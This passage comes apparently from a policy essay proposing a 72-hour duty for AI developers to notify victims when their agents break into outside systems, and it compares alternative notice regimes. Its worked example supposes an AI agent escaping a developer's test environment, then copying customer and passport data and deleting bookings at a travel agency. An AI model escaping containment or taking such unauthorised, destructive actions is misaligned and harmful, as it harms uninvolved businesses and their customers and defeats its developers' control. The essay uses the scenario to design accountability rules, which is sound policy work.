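The 72 hours would start when anyone responsible for testing or security, including a contractor, traced an agent's activity to an outside system. A developer couldn't delay the deadline by waiting for a senior manager to understand what had happened. In a case like the 2025 espionage campaign, the developer would have to warn each victim as it identified them, even if the investigation took ten days. The police could ask for a short delay if a warning might alert a criminal.

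Direct notice also works across borders. The 2026 survey of middle powers found that ten of the 20 jurisdictions it examined have no reporting duty of their own, though two of these, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. In the other eight, there may be no national authority that would learn of a break-in at a business, but the developer could still notify the business directly.

### The draft applied to one break-in

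Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent gets out of its developer's test environment and into the booking system of a small Californian travel agency.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March | The agent copies 6,000 customer records and deletes 40 bookings. |
| Monday 8 March | The developer's weekly search flags the activity. |
| Tuesday 9 March | An engineer traces it to the travel agency, which starts the 72 hours. |
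| Thursday 11 March | The developer emails the agency and sends a copy to the government office. The agency's owner takes the email for a scam. |
| Friday 12 March | The office telephones the owner, who changes the passwords and restores the bookings from a backup. |
| Thursday 8 April | The full notice reveals that the agent also copied 200 passport numbers. |
| Sunday 11 April | California's 30-day limit for the agency to write to its own customers runs out, counting from 12 March. |

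The owner learns of the break-in ten days after it happened, in time to restore the bookings before most of the customers travel. The AI laws now in force in California would probably not require the developer to tell anyone.

The example also shows a weakness in the draft. A genuine email from an AI company saying that its software has broken into your business looks very like a scam, so the government office would need to confirm each notice, for instance by publishing a reference number that recipients could check.

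The full notice also arrives only three days before the agency's own deadline. A conscientious owner might have written to her customers weeks earlier without mentioning their passports. Developers should have to send a correction as soon as they learn something that would change what the recipient should do, rather than waiting until the thirtieth day.

Finally, the agency has to pay for letters to 6,000 people because of the developer's mistake. At $2 a letter, that is $12,000 before legal advice. Breach laws put this cost on whoever holds the data, which is hard to justify when the developer's agent was the intruder, so the duty should make the developer pay.

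The draft would have failed if the agent had been working for a customer that kept the only records, because the developer's search would have found nothing and the draft doesn't bind the customer. Lawmakers could extend the draft to companies that run large numbers of agents, but a florist who uses one agent to order stock can't be expected to audit the agent's logs every week.

### Wider and weaker versions

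| Version | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of any harm to which an AI system contributed | Constant monitoring of users and a very large number of notices | People ignore the notices, and developers dispute causation |
| The narrow duty, plus notice of known flaws to users and deployers | Searches of some private conversations; more work for deployers | Developers define flaws so narrowly that few qualify |
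| The narrow duty | Weekly searches, audits and investigations | It misses most harm from chatbots, bias and open-weight models |
| Reports to an agency, which decides whom to tell | Staff to read the reports and find victims | The agency is slow, or keeps the report confidential |
| A voluntary code | Little for developers | Developers leave out incidents that are dull or embarrassing |

A duty to notify users of every harmful answer would be unmanageable. If a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and gives one in 10,000 of them a harmful answer, its developer would have to send 50,000 notices a week. To find those answers, it would first have to examine almost everything its users wrote. Many recipients would not have followed the bad advice, and some would soon stop paying attention to the notices.

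Requiring developers to report to a government agency would burden them less, but the travel agency would hear of the break-in only if an official decided to pass on the report. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring the government agency to warn every identifiable victim within a fixed time, though it would then need enough staff to do so.

A voluntary code might persuade the best-known developers to notify people their systems harm, since they have reputations to protect and have already warned some victims without a code. But hospitals had similar reasons to be open with patients, and voluntary frameworks in Britain and Australia made little progress. Victoria's experience suggests that a legal duty would not guarantee openness either, so an auditor should compare a sample of the notices with the developer's logs.

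Adding known flaws is the most promising way to widen the notification rule, because the 900 people given the wrong dose and the 700 rejected women would then be notified. Legislators could start with break-ins and add known flaws once developers have shown they can search for a specific wrong answer without staff reading unrelated conversations.
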